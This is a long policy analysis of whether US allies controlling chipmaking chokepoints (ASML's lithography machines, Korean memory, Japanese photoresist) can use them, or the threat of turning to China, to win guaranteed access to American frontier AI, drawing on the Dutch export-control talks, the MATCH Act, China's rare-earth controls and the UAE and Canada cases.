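American companies design most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, so the machines, memory and chemicals mostly go to Asia. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) identifies TSMC as the largest customer of ASML, the Dutch machine maker. A Dutch ban on exports to the United States alone would delay some American factories but leave most AI chip production unaffected. To hurt American AI companies, the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan too. It has no quarrel with Taiwan, and European companies buy chips from the same factories.

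Even a complete stop would only slow the growth of American compute, because chips already installed in data centres would keep working. If American AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for quarterly chip sales worldwide, three months without new chips would leave the United States with about 20% less compute than it would otherwise have had, and a year would leave it with 60% less. The ally would get no new chips either, so it would not catch up in the meantime.

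The table compares the three inputs. The times are rough estimates because no ally has ever completely cut off supply, and the Korean and Japanese shares are approximate.

| Input | Share of world supply | Time to replace | Delay before fewer new AI chips arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines (Netherlands) | 100% | Probably a decade or more | A year or more, but only months if repairs stop too |
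| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | About four fifths | Two to three years | One to three months |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips (Japan) | About nine tenths | One to three years | Three to six months |

**Lithography.** ASML makes every machine in the world that prints with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength. Japan's Nikon is its only competitor in immersion machines, the most capable DUV type. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* why EUV is hard to copy. A laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius to produce the light, and each light source has more than 450,000 parts. Only Germany's Zeiss can make the mirrors. Canon has long worked on an alternative that stamps patterns onto the silicon, but nobody has yet made stamps that last.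 ASML began investing in EUV around 1996, and the first chips made with it went on sale in 2019.

ASML now makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If chipmakers had 300 in use (a round number for illustration) and deliveries stopped, they would have 19% fewer machines than planned after one year and 32% fewer after two. The effect on AI would be smaller at first, because chipmakers use the same machines for phone and laptop processors, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity.

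Stopping repairs would hurt customers sooner than withholding new machines. ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' factories, and some of the work, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, takes experience that customers can't get from a manual. But a company that stops repairing machines it has already sold gives every customer a reason to look for another supplier, even if finding one takes a decade.

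**Memory.** Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Manufacturers attach the memory to the processor near the end of production, so a shortage would hold up nearly finished chips. If Micron kept supplying its fifth of the market and nothing else changed, the compute shortfall after a year would be about 48% instead of 60%.

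Withholding memory chips is probably the fastest way for an ally to hurt American AI, but it would be ruinous for South Korea. Chips of all kinds made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025. Its memory makers would lose their best customers to Micron, which would have every incentive to expand.

**Materials.** Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print its pattern, and Tokyo Electron dominates the equipment that applies and develops it. Japanese companies also supply about half the world's silicon wafers. Withholding new equipment would take effect slowly, for the same reason that withholding new lithography machines would. Withholding photoresist would take effect sooner, because factories use it up and it doesn't keep well enough for them to store years' worth.

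Japan has used such materials against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Japan still granted licences, and Korean factories kept running. But Korean chipmakers found other suppliers of one of the materials, hydrogen fluoride, and Japanese producers lost much of that business. The controls won Japan little, as Seoul gave no ground on compensation until 2023, when a new president wanted better relations with Tokyo.

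### The Dutch–American talks of 2022–24

The Netherlands has never withheld chipmaking machines from the United States to win a concession. The nearest thing to a test of its bargaining power is a dispute over machines it wanted to sell to China.

The Dutch had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and encouraged its allies to adopt similar controls. It particularly wanted the Netherlands to restrict DUV immersion machines. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington couldn't simply impose this, "because the Americans need us too."

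President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month the two governments reached an unpublished deal. In June the Netherlands began requiring licences to export ASML's three most advanced immersion models, but in September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

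In October 2023 Washington also acted on its own, extending American controls to less advanced ASML models if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. It claimed authority over these Dutch machines through a "0% de minimis" rule, which brought a machine under American law if it had any American content. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the newer models. In September they adopted matching controls on the older, less advanced models, and the United States stopped applying its own rule to them.

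In December 2024 the United States issued further controls under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology or software. The new controls covered ASML machines that companies re-exported from third countries.

### What the officials remembered

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about these talks. The results appeared in May 2026 in the newsletter *Features and Targets* as a preview of a longer paper. Dylan coded the answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have restricted exports on the same timetable without American pressure, and recorded the reasons officials gave for American restraint. ASML was meant to be an easy case, because if a company with a complete monopoly gave its government no leverage, allies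 in weaker positions could hardly expect any.

The Dutch seem to have bargained successfully in some respects. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, especially Lam Research, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese companies manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, then a senior Commerce Department official, called them a "down payment". The Dutch then had months before their own controls began, and ASML had several more months of sales. Even the October 2023 rule helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. Officials on both sides recognised ASML's importance, but they also credited a small, technically capable Dutch team and Rutte's personal attention.

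The Dutch won less than this suggests. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, including the delay. The surge in sales to China surprised the Dutch government as well, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive for it. One former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

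Washington could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the beginning. One official described it as a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it wanted its allies to cooperate voluntarily, though some had also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former American official named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

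That is striking, because these were the officials a Dutch threat would have had to frighten. But the evidence comes from a small number of interviews, and former officials may not like to admit that a smaller ally worried them. They also served under a president who was unusually attached to alliances.

The finding is also limited because the Netherlands was defending ASML's sales to China in these talks, not asking for access to AI. It could credibly have threatened to keep selling, since the sales were profitable, but this threat was not very harmful because Washington could impose most of the restrictions itself. A threat to withhold EUV machines from the factories that make American chips was not credible, because carrying it out would have hurt both sides enormously. The Dutch would have more at stake in a dispute over losing all frontier models, which might make a threat to withhold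 the machines more believable.

The Netherlands benefited from American restraint, as Blankenship's theory of reassurance would predict. When the United States holds back because it values an ally's cooperation, that ally has a kind of leverage. But this leverage came from the alliance as a whole rather than from ASML, and several of the officials later thought they should have pushed harder or faster.

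From the case, Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same area or in others, for as long as the dispute requires.

Comparing the two sides' losses is a useful rule of thumb, but bargaining theory requires each side to compare its own losses with the prize, as in Fearon's model. Suppose an ally would lose 6 and the leader 3 from a one-month stop, after which the leader would grant access worth 10 to the ally and lose another 2 by doing so. The ally loses more than the leader during the stop but still gains 4 overall, while the leader loses 5 instead of the 2 it would have lost by granting access at once. For the Netherlands, the hardest condition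 to meet is withstanding the American response.

### How the United States could reply

Suppose the Dutch government refused to license exports of EUV machines to Taiwan and the United States until the US government guaranteed access to frontier models. The United States would have escalation dominance if it could answer each Dutch step with a more painful one that the Dutch could not match.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule would let Washington respond quickly but imperfectly. The rule can forbid ASML's sales but can't compel them, so it wouldn't bring back the missing machines. It could close ASML's other markets, and ASML has almost no home market to fall back on, having earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue in Europe, according to Casteels. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.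 If the Dutch stopped sales to Taiwan and the United States, and Washington blocked sales to China, ASML would lose most of its customers and couldn't sell the withheld machines to China instead.

Next, Washington could cut off ASML's supply of American parts. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, develops and builds the EUV light source. ASML also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. An industry consortium led by Intel developed the technology in the 1990s. ASML joined the consortium, but tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out.

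Without the light sources, ASML could not finish an EUV machine for anybody. But the US government would hesitate to withhold them, because doing so would prolong the shortage it wanted to end. The Dutch government could lift its export stop in a day, whereas ASML's factory in Veldhoven would take much longer to restart once it had lost its suppliers and laid off its staff. Dylan describes the result of a Dutch stop as "mutually assured destruction at best", which suggests that the American threat to retaliate also has a credibility problem.

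Washington may have better options elsewhere. It could put tariffs on Dutch goods, restrict Dutch banks' access to dollars or share less intelligence. The Dutch air force also depends on American parts and software for its F-35 fighters. The Netherlands has little to withhold in return in these areas. One official told Dylan that in a cycle of retaliation, "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

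Even if the United States could win a long dispute, it might prefer to grant a small Dutch request rather than quarrel with a NATO member and accept a year of delays to chip factories. The American advantage is greatest over large demands, such as a permanent guarantee of access, but those are also the demands most likely to justify the risk for the Dutch.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon remove some of the discretion that protected the Dutch in 2022–24. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would press allies to copy American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The sponsors' case is partly commercial. They argue that stricter American controls make American companies lose sales that Dutch and Japanese companies can still make (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

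The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would first direct American officials to seek countrywide controls from allied suppliers, or other controls with the same practical effect. Allies would have 150 days to comply. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Casteels writes that this would extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to any machine with even one American component, which covers nearly everything ASML makes.

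The sponsors have since softened the proposal. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower version that still restricts DUV immersion machines throughout China. In later negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission, according to Faisal. ASML could still lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and in early December the bank JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

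The Dutch government has responded to the Match Act by trying to be a reliable partner rather than by threatening to withhold ASML's machines. This suggests that ASML's monopoly doesn't give it a usable threat, since this would be a good time to use one. The government joined Pax Silica in June, hoping to persuade Congress that further restrictions were unnecessary, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). By late June, ministers had made two trips to Washington over the bill (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

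Dutch statements became sharper in the autumn. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December parliament and then the cabinet wrote to Congress. Parliament argued that the restrictions could undermine the American technological lead (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). None of these statements included a threat to withhold machines.

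The bill came close to passing that month. Leaders in both houses had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego then called the proposal too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). As of December 8, Congress had not voted, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for two days of talks.

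The Dutch government would welcome a postponement of the bill, but a delay would be little evidence of the power of ASML's monopoly. Gallego still expects enough support for further restrictions on China, and sponsors from both parties could reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

If the MATCH Act passes, it would also change later negotiations. An administration can relax the controls whenever it likes, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a statute would make them much harder to change. An American president could then tell the Dutch that only Congress could help them, like the negotiators in Schelling's example who work under fixed instructions. But the president would also have less to offer the Dutch in return for their cooperation.

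### The case for indispensability

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel take a more hopeful view, which they call sovereignty through indispensability. In Casteels's summary, they argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced lithography out of China. Chatham House likewise calls ASML's position a "geopolitical bargaining chip" and recommends that middle powers specialise in parts of the AI supply chain that others need.

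Casteels accepts the reasoning but objects that Europe doesn't hold the leverage. Export control is a national power under EU law, and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. The United States could also do without Dutch consent more easily than the Netherlands could replace American markets and components, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule gives Washington another way to restrict Dutch exports.

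That route has limits. American law probably reaches ASML less easily than Dutch law does, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to give allies 150 days to act first. Dutch officials can inspect ASML's factory and records directly, while American officials have to enforce their rules from abroad. Each time Washington applies its rules to foreign machines, it also gives ASML and its suppliers another reason to replace American parts. They could not replace the San Diego light source soon, but smaller components would be easier to replace. American officials took this risk seriously in 2022–24, even though they did not fear retaliation.

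Because ASML is indispensable, the Dutch may have some influence over how Washington treats the company, but not enough to demand access to American AI. The allies beside important sea passages were in a similar position during the Cold War.

The Dutch government could follow Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into smaller ones. If the US placed a new restriction on access to models, the Dutch could delay export licences for two of the year's 70 EUV machines by a month, which would cost ASML little. But the US could then delay a shipment of components by a month, and it would have many more such measures left when the Dutch ran out.

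Chatham House advises middle powers to use their chokepoints to make offers, trading specialised capabilities to frontier AI companies for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. This avoids the credibility problem, because a supplier that offers faster delivery doesn't have to damage itself to prove that it is serious. Dylan expects ASML to become an important bottleneck as demand for compute grows, so a place near the front of its queue should become more valuable. But ASML sells to chipmakers, not to Anthropic or OpenAI, and decides whom to serve first. The Dutch government would need to persuade or pay it to give up some of that freedom.

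### Why China's rare-earth controls worked

In 2025 China showed that withholding an input could win concessions from the United States. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. On April 4, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Shipments fell sharply, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short.

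In May the United States and China agreed a truce, and the United States cut its new tariffs on China from 145% to 30%. China's export controls were only part of the reason, because tariffs that high were also hurting American importers. Washington then accused Beijing of delaying export licences and retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and other goods. It lifted the software restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up shipments.

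The United States made its clearest concession in the autumn. In late September it had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. China responded on October 9 with much broader rare-earth controls, covering foreign goods with even small amounts of Chinese material. On October 30 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and the United States also lowered its tariffs by ten percentage points. Suspending an export control in a trade deal mattered because American officials had usually treated such controls as a security matter that was not open to negotiation.

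China had several advantages that the Netherlands lacks. Factories felt the shortage of rare earths and magnets within weeks, while withholding new lithography machines would take a year or more to reduce chip production. China also had much less to lose, because rare earths and magnets earn it a few billion dollars a year out of more than $3.5 trillion in exports, whereas ASML is the largest company in the Netherlands. Beijing could also rely on its companies to obey without campaigning publicly against the government.

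The United States had no equivalent of the San Diego light source either, because Chinese refineries did not need any American component to supply their customers. It did hurt China in other ways. But China had no American military protection to lose, and by April 2025 it already faced tariffs that threatened much of its trade with the United States. Like a dissatisfied state in Powell's model, it therefore had less to lose from a confrontation than an ally on good terms would.

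China's success also gave the United States a reason to build its own supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If the United States builds enough rare-earth capacity, China's next threat will be weaker. An ally that used its chokepoint would give American companies and officials the same incentive to find a replacement.

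Of the inputs that allies supply, Japan's specialised chemicals are the most like rare earths. They earn far less than the chips that depend on them, and a shortage would affect factories within months. But Japan would have to cut off Taiwan to put pressure on the United States, and it relies on American forces to deter China from attacking Japan or Taiwan. Cutting off the chemicals could do as much harm as cutting off Chinese magnets, but a Japanese government would be risking far more than Beijing did.

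## Turning to China

An ally that stops exporting to the United States loses the income and gets nothing in return unless Washington makes concessions. If the ally turned to China instead, China might compensate it. China has its own AI systems to offer, and it wants the chips and machines that American pressure has kept it from buying.

In May 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argued that middle powers should take the option of turning to China seriously. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and other countries to fall far behind as a result. But the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Forethought advises the allies to give that help and to insist in return on access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable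 access for their armed forces.

An ally that Washington refused access to frontier AI would have few alternatives. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up by building their own models, which leaves China as "the only other game in town for frontier AI". If China offered access and the United States didn't, allies would have little reason to keep sending the United States chips or supporting it diplomatically and militarily. Ultimately, they would have to threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, but thinks that may change as governments realise what powerful AI means for their security.

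The argument works better against a complete cut-off than as a way to get better terms. Suppose the best American model is worth 60 a year to an ally, last year's American model 52 and the best Chinese model 50. If Washington withholds only the best model, the ally will use last year's, so its threat to turn to China is a bluff. If Washington withholds both, the ally will turn to China without needing to threaten anything. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout the June 2026 shutdown.

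Forethought also suggests friendlier ways to secure access. Allies could host data centres for American developers, invest in the companies, or use so much American AI that the developers come to depend on them as customers. Using that much American AI makes the Chinese option less credible, because an ally that has built American models into all its ministries would also lose more by leaving.

### Four steps of rising cost

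Turning to China could mean anything from downloading a Chinese model to changing sides in a military rivalry. The table gives rough judgements of what each step would involve.

| Step | Gain for the ally | Loss for the ally | Harm to the United States | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Chinese open-weight models | A cheap model that nobody can switch off | Some months of progress, and possible American penalties | Small | Weeks or months |
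| Buying Chinese chips and cloud services | Computing power that Washington doesn't supply, if China has any to spare | Performance, control over data, and possible breaches of American export rules | Small to moderate | Years |
| Selling chips and equipment to China instead of the United States | Chinese money, and perhaps favoured access to Chinese models | Its best customers and American components | Very large | Years |
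| Changing security alignment | Perhaps less pressure from Beijing | American military protection and intelligence | Very large | Decades |

An ally can try a Chinese model without asking anyone. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which it planned to release as an open-weight model. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. An office that tries a model like Kimi K3 and dislikes it can go back to an American one after some testing.

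American developers would lose sales, but not many. If customers in one allied country provide 4% of a developer's revenue and a quarter of them switch, the developer loses 1%. A company whose sales double every year would make that up in about five days. Most customers who switched would still run their models on American-designed chips.

Washington may care more about the indirect effects. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that foreign users help Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In response, the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and two security agencies considered advising against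 the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Allied governments can't easily exploit this concern, because a threat wins concessions only if the ally can also promise not to carry it out. French companies download Qwen because it is cheap, and the French government could not easily stop them if Washington offered a favour in return. It could offer to keep Chinese models out of public offices, but many governments would do that anyway for security reasons.

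Buying Chinese AI chips is riskier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because it believed Huawei had made them with American technology. An ally could use Chinese cloud services instead, but its data would then pass through servers that Beijing can inspect or switch off.

Britain's experience with Huawei's 5G equipment shows how hard this step is to undo. In January 2020 the government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the network, despite American objections. In May the United States made the Chinese option worse, rather than making Britain a better offer, by using the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cut Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. Britain responded in July by reversing its decision and ordering phone companies to remove the equipment by the end of 2027,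 at an expected cost of up to £2 billion.

Selling chips to China instead of the United States would shrink the American lead over China far more than withholding them would. The United States has about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China has about 10%, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. If allies had withheld chips worth 10 percentage points of the American share, the ratio would have been 6.2 to 1. If they had sold those chips to China, it would have been 62 to 20, or about 3 to 1.

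Few allies could do this. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a Taiwanese government would be very unlikely to strengthen a state that threatens to invade it. Japan has similar fears. The Netherlands could not deliver new EUV machines to China without the light sources from San Diego. South Korea's memory makers use American equipment, and since December 2024 American rules have restricted their sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. In late November 2026 Washington was weighing further curbs on China's purchases of AI memory and chipmaking equipment, according to AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

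An ally could more believably threaten to sell to China as well as to the United States. Selling to both would be profitable, and the ally would keep its American customers unless Washington retaliated. This position gained the Dutch some time in 2022–24, but Washington could impose most of the export restrictions without them.

Changing security alignment is the least believable step. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces against China and North Korea, and European governments fear Russia, which China has supported economically throughout its war in Ukraine. Realignment would also be very hard to reverse. After New Zealand turned away the USS Buchanan in 1985, no American warship visited the country until 2016. A milder option is to stay in the alliance but stop supporting American technology policy, for example by refusing to copy new export controls. Washington would mind that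 less, but it might believe the threat.

The most credible steps therefore tend to hurt the United States least, partly because small steps change little for either side. The United States is also involved in the large steps, as a supplier of components, a customer or a protector, and can make them more painful for the ally, while it has much less control over somebody downloading a file.

### What China has to offer

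Chinese models have improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For a tax office or a hospital, a model six months behind the frontier may be good enough.

Forethought's argument, however, rests on national security, where Chinese models are weaker. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American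 models found a way to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The gap may be smaller for an ally than these scores suggest. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary foreign customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A defender testing its own networks could therefore find an unrestricted Chinese model more useful than a stronger American one that refuses. Criminals can download the same weights, so a ministry that runs them can at least see what many of its attackers can do.

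China's developers may struggle to keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies have partly made up for this through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September American developers began policing distillation more aggressively. Researchers at DeepSeek estimate that losing it completely could widen the gap with American developers to about nine months, from between three and six, according to Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026).

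Chips are an even greater problem. Chinese suppliers expected to provide about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, but Chinese demand exceeded five million (China Money Network 2026, *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage*). By August, Huawei had sold out of Ascend 910C chips even in China (Liang 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In November, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

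Chinese companies have been renting computing power abroad to fill the gap. Foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to them, and before November the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected the amount to nearly triple by the end of 2027. A new American rule took effect on November 19. It requires data centres outside the United States to get an American licence before providing Chinese customers with significant computing power, according to Kok and colleagues. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presented it as a way to stop China getting around the limits on chip shipments (BIS 2026). The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), which Parekh names as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

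An ally that asked Beijing for a large delivery of AI chips in late 2026 would therefore be competing with Alibaba and DeepSeek for them. Chinese developers also use the same scarce chips to serve their foreign customers. But the shortage also makes China willing to offer more for Korean memory or Dutch chipmaking machines, which raises the offer that Washington may have to match. China could offer money, rare earths or access to its market, but not a model better than the ones it has.

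Beijing also has doubts about sharing its best models. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to these models. The talks covered both open and closed models, though any limits might apply only to future releases, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials worried about what America's Mythos model could do to Chinese software, and wanted to protect China's rival to it. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models off the open internet or inside the country.

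The rules the ministry proposed on October 16 were milder. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies but exempt models that foreigners use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would also be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

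The exemptions are least helpful for the models an ally most needs, which are those it can run on its own servers and Beijing cannot switch off. Beijing wants closer oversight of these models and is more willing to sell access over the internet, which it can stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

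An ally can keep any model it has already downloaded, but it has no right to the next one. If Beijing stopped open releases when the best Chinese model was seven months behind the AI leader, an ally relying on that model would be 19 months behind a year later.

### The UAE gives up its Chinese suppliers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best example of a country that used its ties with China to get American AI technology. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology to China, and in 2023 the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to parts of the Middle East.

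In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had sold its shares in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, with the support of the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for an enormous data-centre campus, and in November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

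The UAE could bargain with its ties to China because they were real and Washington could check that they had ended. G42's Huawei equipment therefore gave it more leverage than speeches about diversification would have. But the ties had also hurt the UAE. Talks about buying American F-35 fighters stalled in 2021, partly because the UAE would not remove Huawei from its phone network. After Xiao's announcement, the UAE waited nearly two years for the large chip licence, and during that time it also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

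The UAE also got something that closer allies already had. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule, which never took effect, that would have capped chip sales to most countries. It exempted 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the UK and Canada, but not the UAE. If G42 had never worked with Huawei, it might have got its chips sooner. To copy the UAE, Japan would have to become dependent on China and then seek a reward for ending that dependence, and Washington would have strong reason to punish it for becoming dependent.

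The countries also differ in other ways. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so it had less to lose by dealing with China. It supplies nothing essential to American chipmakers, but it has plenty of cheap energy and money to invest. It also wanted to buy chips that Nvidia was eager to sell.

### Canada's deal with Beijing

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reached a trade deal with China in Beijing. Canada, which had been charging a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, agreed to let in up to 49,000 a year at 6.1%. In return, Carney expected China to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola seed from about 85% to 15%.

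President Trump at first said that Carney should sign a deal with China. Eight days later Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made such a deal. More than two thirds of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so the tariff would have been ruinous. Carney replied that Canada did not intend to negotiate a free-trade agreement with China and was only settling a few disputes. The North American trade agreement already required Canada to warn its partners before starting free-trade negotiations with China.

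Carney kept the limited deal with China but ruled out the larger step. The deal was worth making because it helped Canadian farmers whatever Washington did, but it gave Canada little leverage over the United States. Canada had not made it conditional on any American concession, and Washington's immediate response was a threat.

That threat may itself have been a bluff, because American refineries and carmakers depend on Canadian oil and parts, but Carney could not be sure. The dispute was about cars and canola, so it is weak evidence of what Washington would do to keep an ally from adopting Chinese AI. But it suggests that an American president may punish a fairly modest move towards China if it looks like the start of a bigger one. An ally that takes small steps to make a large threat believable, as Schelling recommends, runs the same risk.

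### Would Washington pay to keep an ally?

Washington might sell dependable access to an ally to keep Huawei out of the market. The best evidence is its decision in 2025 to loosen controls on Nvidia's chips for China, a rival, apparently for the same reason. Reiners writes that Chinese open-weight models could be "irresistible" to Europeans because of their price and performance.

By the end of 2026 this evidence looked weaker. The November rule reduced China's access to American computing power, but it also gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. According to Parekh, Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was stopping all sales to China. Washington still feared losing customers, but other concerns now outweighed that fear. An ally that threatens to buy from Huawei needs to know which concern will be stronger when it negotiates.

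A dispute with the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix supports the same conclusion. The company wanted American licences to equip its factory in Dalian, China, and argued that higher production there would help pay for new plants in New York. American officials held up the approval, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). By early December, SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had dropped its plan to invest about $45 billion in the New York plants. Meanwhile, the administration was threatening South Korean chipmakers with higher tariffs unless they produced more in the United States (Lee 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

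SK Hynix was a company trying to finance a factory, and South Korea was not threatening to change sides. Different American offices may also have handled the licences and tariffs with little coordination. Still, Washington gave up a very large investment rather than allow more chipmaking in China. That is a bad sign for an ally that hopes to be rewarded for its loyalty.

The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have been evaluating equipment from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC for their factories in China, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Such preparation can make a threat to leave credible. Using the equipment would make the factories less dependent on American licences, but it would not help South Korea replace American AI models.

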